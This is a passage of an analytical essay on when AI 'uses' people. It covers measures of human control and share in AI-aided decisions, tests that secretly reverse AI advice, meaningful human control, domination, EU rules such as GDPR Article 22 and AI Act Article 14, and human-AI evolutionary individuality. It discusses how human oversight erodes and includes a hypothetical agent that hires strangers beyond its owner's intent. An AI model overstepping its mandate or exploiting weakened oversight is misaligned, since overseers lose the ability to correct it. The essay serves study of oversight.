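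People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give as examples courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. The editors of such a journal still want to publish sound research, but they have far more to check and no more time to do it. This can happen even if no AI is trying to make the journal fail or achieves any goal of its own. A single scale with people at one end and AI at the other fits such cases poorly, because the total amount of control can shrink.

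The definition is incomplete as a measure. Chin and colleagues say that control is not all or nothing, but their formal version gives only a "yes" or "no" for each pairing of a goal with a system. The degrees have to come from the number of goals a person controls and from how often an attempt must succeed to count as reliable, a threshold they leave to the context. One could fill the gap by comparing how often people reach a goal with how often the same outcome would have occurred anyway.

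However, that success rate would also rise whenever people settled for easier goals. A driver who stops wanting regular hours will get what he wants more often. Chin and colleagues try to catch such cases through the goal-setting requirement, and they count a recommender that leads people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones as a cause of lost control. But somebody has to decide which goals are productive, and a success rate doesn't measure that.

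### The human share of a decision

Suppose a lender uses an AI to recommend whether to approve or refuse each loan application, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, every reviewer is an approver, including the one who reads nothing. The measure that Douer and Meyer propose uses the record of decisions instead. The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the outcomes once we know the AI's output, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcomes:

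human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is the AI's output, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Entropy is usually measured in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. If the AI's output always determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains once we know the output, and the human share is 0. If the outcome is independent of the output, all of the uncertainty remains, and the share is 1.

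To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the AI recommends approving half of the applications and that the reviewer overrides approvals and refusals equally often. The outcomes are then evenly split and their total uncertainty is one bit. If q is the proportion of recommendations that the reviewer overrides, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

If a reviewer overrides 20% of recommendations, the two terms are 0.46 and 0.26. They add up to 0.72 bits, or a human share of 72%.

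| Recommendations overridden | Remaining uncertainty | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 72% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 29% |
| 0.5% | 0.045 bits | 4.5% |

The share is always larger than the override rate in this table, because rare, unpredictable overrides add a lot of uncertainty relative to their number. But the share falls quickly as overrides become rarer. A reviewer who changes one outcome in 200 has a share of less than a twentieth, even though they still have the final say on every loan.

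Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an idealised operator of an automated weapon, who combines the machine's output with their own judgement in the best possible way and agrees with the weapon's designers about how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other things, the operator's share drops below 20%, even with a final say over every strike. The share is the same whether the weapon waits for permission or fires unless the operator objects, although Sheridan and Verplank put those two arrangements at different levels. A tired operator, unlike the idealised one, might fail to make a decision, and the weapon would then hold fire under the first arrangement but fire under the second, which could kill someone.

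The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are, because the operator then has a reason to discount the machine's advice. The calculation also strictly requires the system's behaviour to be stable over time. If a reviewer gradually stops checking, an average over the year won't show the change, so Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at intervals.

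Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors who used the length of a rectangle to decide whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed whether a classification system had classified the item as defective. For half of the students, the lengths of good and bad items overlapped so much that the task was hard. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly.

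As the model predicted, the students' share was smaller with the better system and larger when they could judge the rectangles well themselves. In three of the four combinations, it was within 13 percentage points of the ideal share. In the fourth, which paired the hard task with the accurate system, the students' share was 46% and the ideal was 12%. This group separated good items from bad less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Their larger share in the decisions came with less success in reaching the goal, so by the definition of Chin and colleagues they had less control.

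A person can get a larger share without exercising any judgement. A loan reviewer who overrides one recommendation in five at random, without opening the files, gets the same 72% as one who finds real mistakes in a fifth of them. The formula counts all the uncertainty that remains once the AI's output is known as the person's share, and random choices add as much uncertainty as careful ones. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation gets a share of 0, because anyone who knows the AI's output can predict every outcome.

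Low shares can be misleading too. A reviewer who reads every file closely and agrees with the AI because she finds it right each time has a share of 0, and so does a colleague who agrees each time without reading anything. Even a person who has never seen the recommendations can have a low share. If she and the AI make mistakes independently and each is right 97.5% of the time, they will agree on about 95% of the applications, and her share will be under 30%. They agree because both are responding to the same facts about the applicants, but the formula credits the agreement to the AI.

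### Reversing the advice

The record of ordinary decisions does not distinguish between these reviewers, because it doesn't show what they would have done with different advice. To find out, the lender has to change the advice. Kenton and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to machines when they altered what an AI's actions would achieve and checked whether the AI behaved differently.

Suppose two reviewers both agree with the AI 95% of the time, so both have a human share of about 29%. The lender gives each reviewer a batch of old applications and secretly reverses the AI's recommendation on a random selection of them. One reviewer adopts 10% of the reversed recommendations, and the other adopts 95%.

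| | Adopts genuine recommendations | Adopts reversed recommendations | Reaches the AI's original verdict despite the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Second reviewer | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The two reviewers looked identical in the records, but reversing the AI's advice affects their verdicts very differently. The first reviewer's chance of reaching her original verdict drops by 5 percentage points, from 95% to 90%, so she would have decided nearly all of these cases the same way whatever the AI recommended. The second reviewer's chance drops by 90 points, from 95% to 5%, so the AI was in effect deciding his cases.

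The same comparison exposes the reviewer who overrides a fifth of recommendations at random. He adopts 80% of the genuine recommendations and 80% of the reversed ones, so when the lender reverses the advice, the chance of the original verdict falls from 80% to 20%, a drop of 60 points. The colleague who never reads the files adopts everything, so the drop is 100 points, the maximum. A careful reader who agreed with every genuine recommendation would reject many of the reversed ones as wrong, so her drop would be much smaller.

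A reviewer who ignored both the AI and the files and tossed a coin would score 0. The AI would have no influence over his decisions, but he would hardly be in control of who gets a loan. The test measures only how much the advice changes the outcomes. To judge whether the reviewer lends well, the lender would need other evidence, such as whether the borrowers repaid.

Old applications are better for this test than live ones, because reversing a live recommendation could lead the lender to wrongly refuse someone a mortgage. The lender should reverse only a few recommendations, or the reviewers will become suspicious and check more closely than usual. It should also include borderline cases, because even an inattentive reviewer may notice an obvious error, such as a recommendation to refuse a surgeon with no debts.

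The AI may also have influenced the reviewer before making any recommendation. Suppose it writes the summary at the top of each file and chooses which documents to show. If the lender reverses the AI's recommendation but leaves the summary unchanged, a reviewer who reads only the summary will notice the mismatch and reject the recommendation. She will appear independent, although her whole view of the applicant came from the AI. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the lender has tested the AI's influence on the decision but not its influence through gathering and analysing the information. To test that as well, the lender would have to change the summaries.

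Following reversed advice can also be reasonable. The students with the hard task should have followed the accurate system almost every time. If the experimenters had secretly reversed some of its advice, an ideal student would have followed most of that too, at least until the feedback showed that something was wrong. A high score shows that the outcome depends on the AI, but not that the person was wrong to allow this or that the AI was using them.

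### From a scale to a boundary

A gradient account that relies on several dimensions needs weights to combine them. Each function in the table of cases can be scored 1 if software performs it, 0 if a person does, and ½ if software proposes and a person decides. Navigation scores 1, 1, ½ and 0, an average of 0.63. The agent that pays for photographs scores 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75, which makes it the more automated of the two. But if gathering information counts double, navigation rises to 0.70 and the agent falls to 0.60. Someone worried about surveillance might count it double, while someone worried about accidents would give more weight to acting, and neither would be mistaken about the facts.

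Choosing weights is even harder if the dimensions overlap. In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) reviewed the literature and interviewed nine researchers to find the dimensions on which human-AI systems differ. They grouped these dimensions under agency, interaction and adaptation, and acknowledged that the dimensions are not fully independent. Adding up the scores could therefore count the same feature twice.

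Some systems can be compared without weighting the functions. The ride-hailing app is at least as automated as navigation on every function, and more automated on deciding, because a driver can ignore a suggested turn but cannot set a different fare. A gradient theorist can therefore rank those two and decline to rank navigation against the agent. This partial ranking is a weaker claim than placing every human relation to AI on one line, but it is easier to defend.

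Even a complete ranking would not show where use by the AI begins, because a scale of how much people leave to machines is a poor guide to how much machines use people. At the top of the scale, the software does everything itself, without using anybody. A warehouse that runs entirely on robots, for example, uses no pickers. There is a stronger case that the agent uses the worker with the camera, because it has not automated that part of the job.

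Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, comes closer with a scale for decisions inside organisations. It runs from "Pure Human" to "Pure AI", with "Centaur" (a person leads and AI helps), "Co-equal" and "Minotaur" in between. In a Minotaur, AI drives the decision while people handle the exceptions, lend it legitimacy or take the blame. For example, a hospital's AI system might set the order in which patients receive care, with clinicians able to change it only within limits. Jadad warns that organisations can drift into this position as people challenge the system less, while job titles and signatures stay the same.

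The Minotaur is the strongest candidate on Jadad's scale for "use by the AI", because people there still do things that the arrangement needs but no longer direct it. Jadad doesn't make that claim, and the description alone doesn't establish it. Even if the software sets the order, the hospital's clinicians might be working for the patients, the hospital's managers or both. To call this use by the AI, a gradient theorist would have to add a condition about whose ends the work serves, and categorical accounts rely on that kind of condition.

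The gradient theorist could instead refuse to set a threshold and say only that some people are used more than others, much as one can say who is taller without saying who is tall. This position is consistent, but it only partly answers the ride-hailing driver's complaint, because it could tell him that the app directs his work more than navigation would, but not whether the app is using him.

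## Attempts to draw a sharp line by purpose, oversight and law

On a categorical account, whether the app is using the ride-hailing driver is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether the app meets some condition. Philosophers have proposed conditions about who sets the goal, who oversees the machine and who could stop it, and European lawmakers have turned similar ideas into rules that a court can apply. Most of these conditions work well in easy cases, but in hard cases somebody usually has to decide first how much control or understanding is enough.

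### Who sets the final goal

Under the simplest condition, an AI uses people when the AI, rather than a person, sets the final goal that their work serves. A final goal is one that somebody wants for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. A calculator doesn't meet this condition, because only the person with the sum to do wants an answer. The ride-hailing app doesn't either, because the company sets the goals of matching and pricing, so the driver's complaint is against the company.

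An agent with a vague instruction is a harder case. Suppose an owner tells an agent to "grow the business", and the agent takes this to mean more customers rather than higher profits and pays people to hand out leaflets. The owner set a goal, but the agent chose most of what the leafleters are working towards. If the owner had told it to count a rival's customers at noon, it would have had almost nothing to choose. Instructions can fall anywhere between these two, so the agent's share in setting the goal is a matter of degree.

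Different parts of goal-setting can also come from different sources. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) separates carrying out a step from governing the activity, which includes setting goals and criteria, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. A person can let an AI do all the searching and drafting and still govern, or do most of the work by hand while following a problem, a standard and a direction that the AI supplied. For example, a charity manager who wants to reduce hunger might ask a chatbot how to measure success and adopt its suggestion of counting meals served. If her staff then spend a year trying to raise that count, it may be unclear whether they are serving her goal or the chatbot's criterion.

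Companies face the same difficulty when they deploy agents. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a scheme for recording who decides what in an organisation, includes the question of who "authors or approves" an agent's objective. It warns that this authority is often spread across engineers, purchasing staff and whoever configures the vendor's software. But writing an objective is very different from approving one. If approval counts as setting the goal, a manager who signs an AI-written objective without reading it has still set the goal.

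Where a group sets its goal by voting, the condition can be stated exactly. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* measures human agency by how small decisive coalitions can be and who is in them. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. If a committee of five sets an organisation's aims by majority vote, any three members can decide, so the smallest decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

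| Seats held by AI systems | Groups of three with only people | Mixed groups | Groups of three with only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a five-seat body that decides by majority vote, giving a third seat to an AI system means that the AI systems can form a majority on their own and the people no longer can. The voting rule sets this threshold, so nobody has to choose one.

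But RAND also describes "agenda control", in which AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. If an AI system picks the two proposals that go to a five-person committee, the first row of the table still applies, but the members may never see the goal they would have preferred. A system that drops 98 proposals in a hundred has more influence over the goal than one that drops a single proposal, a difference that counting votes doesn't capture.

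### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted people, rather than computers, to keep control of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what such control involved. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

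Both adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who knows they ought to help someone in the street, but cannot make themselves go out, doesn't meet the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

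A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would change too. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

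The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

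The ranked feed fairly clearly meets the standard of meaningful human control if its managers want people to scroll all evening, know how the ranking achieves this and accept responsibility for it. The standard requires human reasons, which can be bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon unable to obey the laws of war can still be under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. Likewise, a company can fully control a feed and use it to exploit its readers.

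The case of the agent that pays a stranger to photograph a rival's queue is less clear. The agent responds to the owner's immediate reason, which is to find out how busy the shop is, but the owner presumably also wants to avoid getting strangers into trouble. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls such plans, values and commitments "distal reasons" because they are remote from any single action. It argues that control over agents depends on tracking these reasons, and that people should set out their commitments in advance instead of watching every step.

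One could test this by giving the agent news that would make the owner cancel the job, such as a report that the shop's staff had threatened a photographer. If the agent cancels in 17 of 20 such cases, it is tracking the owner's distal reasons to some extent, but the definition doesn't say whether 17 is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may have to set a "reasonable threshold", and that it will vary with the setting. A care robot, for instance, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

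Although tracing looks more like a yes-or-no matter because it requires only one suitable person, that person's understanding can be better or worse. For example, an owner may know that the agent can spend money but not that it can hire people.

Failing either condition would not show that the AI is using anyone, because people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A categorical account of use therefore needs more than these two conditions.

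### Understanding, judgement, override and responsibility

*The coalescent architecture of agency* proposes four criteria for predicting whether human agency persists or erodes when people work with AI: domain understanding, the capacity for critical evaluation, authority to override, and attribution of responsibility. Together they make up "normative directionality". The criteria rest on the view that the AI's computation and the human practices of setting standards and holding people to them can work together but remain different kinds of process.

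The criteria are predictors, but requiring a person to meet all four could turn them into a sharp line. A lawyer who knows the field, checks a chatbot's draft, can reject it and signs the final version clearly passes. A client who copies the same draft into a contract without understanding it fails at least the first two.

The ride-hailing driver meets three of the four conditions. He knows the city, can recognise a bad fare and takes the blame when a passenger arrives late, but he can't change the fare. If the line requires all four, he counts as being used. So does a shop assistant who can't change the prices on a printed list, although nobody would say that the list is using her. We can know that a person can't override a decision without knowing who or what can, or whose ends that power serves.

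All four, including the override, also vary by degree. The clinicians in Jadad's hospital can change the AI system's ordering of patients within limits that could be wide or narrow. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which turns the ideas of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven into properties that engineers can design for, adds that final authority is not enough without the ability to use it. A clinician who may overrule the system but has 20 seconds per patient has very little ability to do so.

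An organisation can always name someone as responsible, which makes responsibility seem a sharper test but also makes it a poor one. *Meaningful human control* treats responsibility as something only humans can have, so the search for a responsible party will always end with a person, however little that person decided. A rival scheme in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper* also includes responsibility, along with oversight, but its other two dimensions are the AI's initiative and the scope of its decisions. The same arrangement could therefore do well under one scheme and badly under the other.

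### Power that nobody can check

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if this never happens. He calls this condition domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Pettit holds that a check on the power, such as a law or a right of appeal, removes domination, while the good character of whoever holds the power does not.

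This condition explains part of the driver's complaint that the other conditions don't. Suppose the company can close his account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. He may drive for years without any trouble, but he still has to protect his ratings and hesitate to complain. Someone who follows a chatbot word for word relies on it completely, but they can usually close it without losing anything else, so the chatbot doesn't dominate them.

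In both cases, a company or a person would do any dominating. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, and that an agent may be an individual or a corporate body but not a mere system or network. So whether an AI could dominate anyone depends on whether it is an agent in the required sense, which Margaryan and the functionalists already dispute.

The hard case is a company that can no longer correct its own dispatch system, perhaps because the engineers who understood it have left and switching it off would halt the business. Neither the drivers nor the managers can check the system's power to cut off the drivers' work. If passing the functional tests is enough to make the system an agent, it dominates both groups. If not, everyone is exposed to a power that nobody controls, but nobody is dominated in Pettit's sense.

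Checks also vary in strength. A right of appeal that succeeds in most deserving cases is a much stronger check than one that succeeds in one in a thousand. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, and his later work suggests a practical standard by which people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. This standard sets a threshold, but where it falls depends on what people in a given society have reason to fear.

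Domination is also different from use. The kind master dominates the slave but might never ask him to do anything, and someone who hires a worker can use him without dominating him if the worker is free to refuse and has plenty of other offers. Domination may still trouble the driver most, but whether the app dominates him is a separate question from whether it uses him.

### When a credit score becomes a decision

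Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

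A lender that automatically refuses applications on its website is clearly making automated decisions. The case is harder when a lender's employee signs the refusal after seeing a score from another company. Such a case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) after a lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. When Hesse's data protection commissioner took no action, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

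In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU went through the three conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR and held that automated credit scoring can itself be an automated decision.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" affecting someone. The Court read this broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
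2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. If the score is the decision, this is easy, because SCHUFA's software produces the score without human involvement.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks draw "strongly" on the score and that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" affects the applicant significantly.

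The Court placed the decision at an earlier point in the process, where no employee was involved, rather than stretching the word "solely" to cover a bank employee's signature. Whether that earlier point counts depends on the word "strongly".

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation of the logic behind the score, and the bank, which might owe one, generally wouldn't have the information. Companies could escape Article 22 by splitting the work between them, leaving what the Court described as a gap in legal protection. It held that scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

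Evidence that low scores lead to refusal "in almost all cases" doesn't quite prove that banks draw strongly on them. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The score accounts for only three of those refusals if the bank would have refused 95 applicants based on its own records, but for 68 if it would have refused 30. The bank would need a test like the one with reversed advice to tell which is the case.

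The legal scholar Nathan Genicot, who welcomed the judgment in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), raises a similar difficulty. The same score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another weighs it with other factors. Yet the credit agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency's score as a decision, and notes that American law already requires agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used.

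The reasoning extends beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An employer who almost always rejects the applicants an AI ranks lowest could be in the same position as the banks.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

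The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The final law also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

### A person who can say no

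Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the person supervising the machine. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These abilities are close to the first three criteria in *The coalescent architecture of agency*.

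The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus has postponed it. Negotiators provisionally agreed on that part on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July and that the new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems in listed areas such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

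A credit-scoring system would clearly fail if it sent out refusals that no one could stop or reverse. A system with a working override and a reviewer who has time for one file in ten is much harder to judge, because the provider may have supplied everything on the list and the reviewer may still miss most of the mistakes.

Article 14 is more exact about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. An inspector can check that two people were involved, but it is harder to tell whether the second looked at the image or simply trusted the first.

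### Lines that rest on graded words

Most of these lines depend on a term that can be met to different degrees. Tracking has to be "sufficient", a bank has to draw "strongly" on a score, and people have to oversee a system "effectively". A gradient theorist can object that the underlying differences are still gradual and that such terms only hide this. Two banks can fall on opposite sides of Article 22 because of a small, unimportant difference in how much they rely on a score.

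"Solely" is an exception, because any human involvement means a decision is not solely automated. A bank could therefore avoid a rule about solely automated decisions by hiring an employee to click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human involvement to be "meaningful" and not a token gesture. Whether involvement is meaningful is a matter of degree, so the guidelines brought back a graded term to prevent evasion.

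Whether a person or a model takes the final action is a clear-cut test, but it doesn't always show who exercised judgement. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* sorts technologies by whether they augment people, configure their choices, simulate their judgement or replace it, and calls these categories "dominant patterns, not exclusive kinds". In this scheme, replacement begins when a system stops proposing and starts acting, for instance when a model sends the contract it has drafted. But a lawyer who sends every draft unread adds no judgement, even though the model only proposed.

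The usual reply is that a line can be justified by its consequences, even if it doesn't mark a natural division. The Court's argument about the gap in protection is an example. If a score counts as a decision, applicants can get an explanation from the only company able to give one, which is a reason to draw the line there whether or not scores and decisions are different kinds of thing. A rule that treated every score as a decision would be simpler to apply, but it would burden agencies whose scores hardly matter to anyone. Choosing between the two rules means weighing that simplicity against the burden on agencies.

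This is a good defence of a legal rule, but it gives little support to the view that the boundary is a matter of kind. The reasons for drawing a legal line, like the reasons for setting a speed limit, don't show that anything besides the law changes there.

Still, quantities that vary by degree can produce a sharp line that nobody has to choose. *Meaningful human control* proposes that people's ability to control a system should be no smaller than their authority over it, and their authority no smaller than their responsibility. All three can vary smoothly, yet there is a definite point at which one exceeds another. A loan reviewer who can properly check 60 files a day passes that point when made to answer for more than 60. The comparison needs a common unit, which is easy to find for loan files and much harder for a news feed. It also identifies people who carry more blame than they can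 reasonably bear, which may be due to an employer's staffing decisions rather than anything the AI is doing.

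## When people and AI would count as one evolutionary individual

Evolutionary biologists have described a boundary that depends on what natural selection acts on, not on a decision by a court or parliament. If people and their AI systems reproduced as pairs, and some pairs left more descendants than others, each pair could be an evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology argues that such a union is possible and that people might not be in charge of it.

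### How separate things become one individual

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out what evolution by natural selection requires. Individuals have to vary, the variation has to affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring have to resemble their parents. For example, rabbits will get faster if fast rabbits leave more young than slow ones and their young tend to be fast too.

These conditions can apply to groups as well as to single animals. Honeybee colonies differ from one another, start new colonies, and resemble the colony their queen came from. Selection therefore acts on whole colonies as well as on individual bees.

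In an evolutionary transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and some insects into colonies. The cells of animals, plants and fungi come from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Mitochondria have lost most of their own genes and can't live outside the cell. Parts also lose independence in the other known transitions. In a body, signals control when most cells divide, and a cell that divides regardless of them can grow into a tumour.

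Selection can act on groups only if they already reproduce, so it is hard to explain how they began to do so. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the surroundings can at first make groups reproduce. He imagines a pond where microbes need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat gets too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed. The mats cannot reproduce by themselves, but the spacing of the reeds makes them vary, leave offspring and pass on their traits. Selection can then favour cells that divide slowly but make their mat last. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding, because the mats may evolve their own way of reproducing and no longer need the reeds.

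Rainey also reports a laboratory version with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and one green, mixed in 60 small wells. Every two days, the experimenters kept the 30 wells with the most even mixture and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each surviving well and used each sample to start a new well. After 35 rounds the wells were still mixed. In a comparison group where the experimenters picked the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every well. This showed that selection among wells had outweighed selection among the cells within them. But the wells reproduced only because the experimenters started each new one. Based on mathematical models, Rainey expects that the two strains would in time evolve ways to keep the mixture balanced without help, but this experiment did not show that.

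### Passing a device from parent to child

In Rainey's human version, a law takes the place of the reeds. It requires everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its user, and requires parents who give a child a device to copy the contents of their own onto it. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, and the law would make their devices do the same without anyone putting AI into human genes.

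Suppose one family's assistant has learned to nag its user into seeing a doctor, and another's has learned to keep its user up all night. If the first family raises more children and each child gets a copy of its assistant, nagging assistants will spread along with the families that use them. The devices depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection on pairs of people and devices to make people increasingly dependent on the devices. Parents might then keep passing the devices down even if the law lapsed.

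He considers this "imminently realizable" and points out that parents already hand down old phones with their apps and information still on them. However, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that included his paper, describes this whole line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the issue.

One objection is that the same argument applies to a hammer, since families hand down hammers and a good one may help its owner prosper. Rainey replies that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so people and AI could come to depend on each other quickly. This is a reason to expect the transition sooner with AI, but it doesn't rule out slower cases, such as farming. Farms differ, a good farm feeds more children, and the heir gets the same farm. If Lewontin's conditions are sufficient, farming families may have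 been forming evolutionary individuals with their land for thousands of years, though few people would say that the land was using them.

Rainey also worries that a government or a religious group could tamper with what parents pass on. A state that added its own instructions to every child's device would be using people through the AI, whether or not biologists counted each child and device as one individual.

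### Three routes, and where language models fall

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that people made AI, whereas the archaeon did not make the bacterium. "Autogenic" means arising from within. Most of what a lineage produces from within, such as duplicated genes, tools and language, affects its evolution without becoming a new evolutionary individual. Transmissible cancers are an exception. Tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils have spread between animals as living cells and evolved as separate lineages for many generations. Rainey argues that something produced from within could also become part of a new individual, and that people might not notice because it began as their tool.

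He describes three routes by which this might happen with AI.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human-AI composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI: a lasting system that shapes how people live | No, though developers update it | No |
| Replicating AI: systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve | Yes, in lineages of its own | It could, if people became reliably coupled to those lineages |
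| Inherited AI: parents pass their systems on to their children | Yes, through a stable rule of transmission | Yes |

Rainey places current language models on the first route. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models accumulate changes, but they don't leave offspring. They can still alter human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live and have children. Dairy farming also altered human evolution. Once people kept herds, adults who could digest milk did better and the ability spread, but farmers and their cows remained separate individuals.

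Models that anyone can download and modify fit the first route less well. People copy them, retrain the copies, and copy the most useful ones again, which gives the models variation, heredity and unequal success. People do the copying, but seedless grape varieties also have ancestors, even though growers propagate them from cuttings. Rainey accepts that it is unclear what counts as reproduction for things people design. Even if these models form lineages, only the AI would be reproducing. The replicating route also requires particular people to stay with particular lineages, which someone who switches chatbots every few months doesn't do.

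The 2026 paper is stricter than an article that Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg published in *PNAS* in 2025. Rainey and Hochberg argued that people and AI could become one individual as they grew more interdependent. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the article's opening, where they ask readers to consider an AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function." The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises the process as AI structuring behaviour, shaping cognition and fostering dependence. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) gives examples including AI's influence on partner choice and careers, and people's reliance on it for memory and decisions.

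All of this could be true of a single system that everybody shares. But human-AI pairs would then differ mainly in the person, so selection among pairs would have little variation to act on. On the 2026 account, persistent AI works like the reeds in the pond. It may help bring about selection on pairs, but unless the pairs reproduce, it stays "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality". Structuring, influence and dependence could therefore all keep growing without producing a new individual.

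### Updates and slow generations

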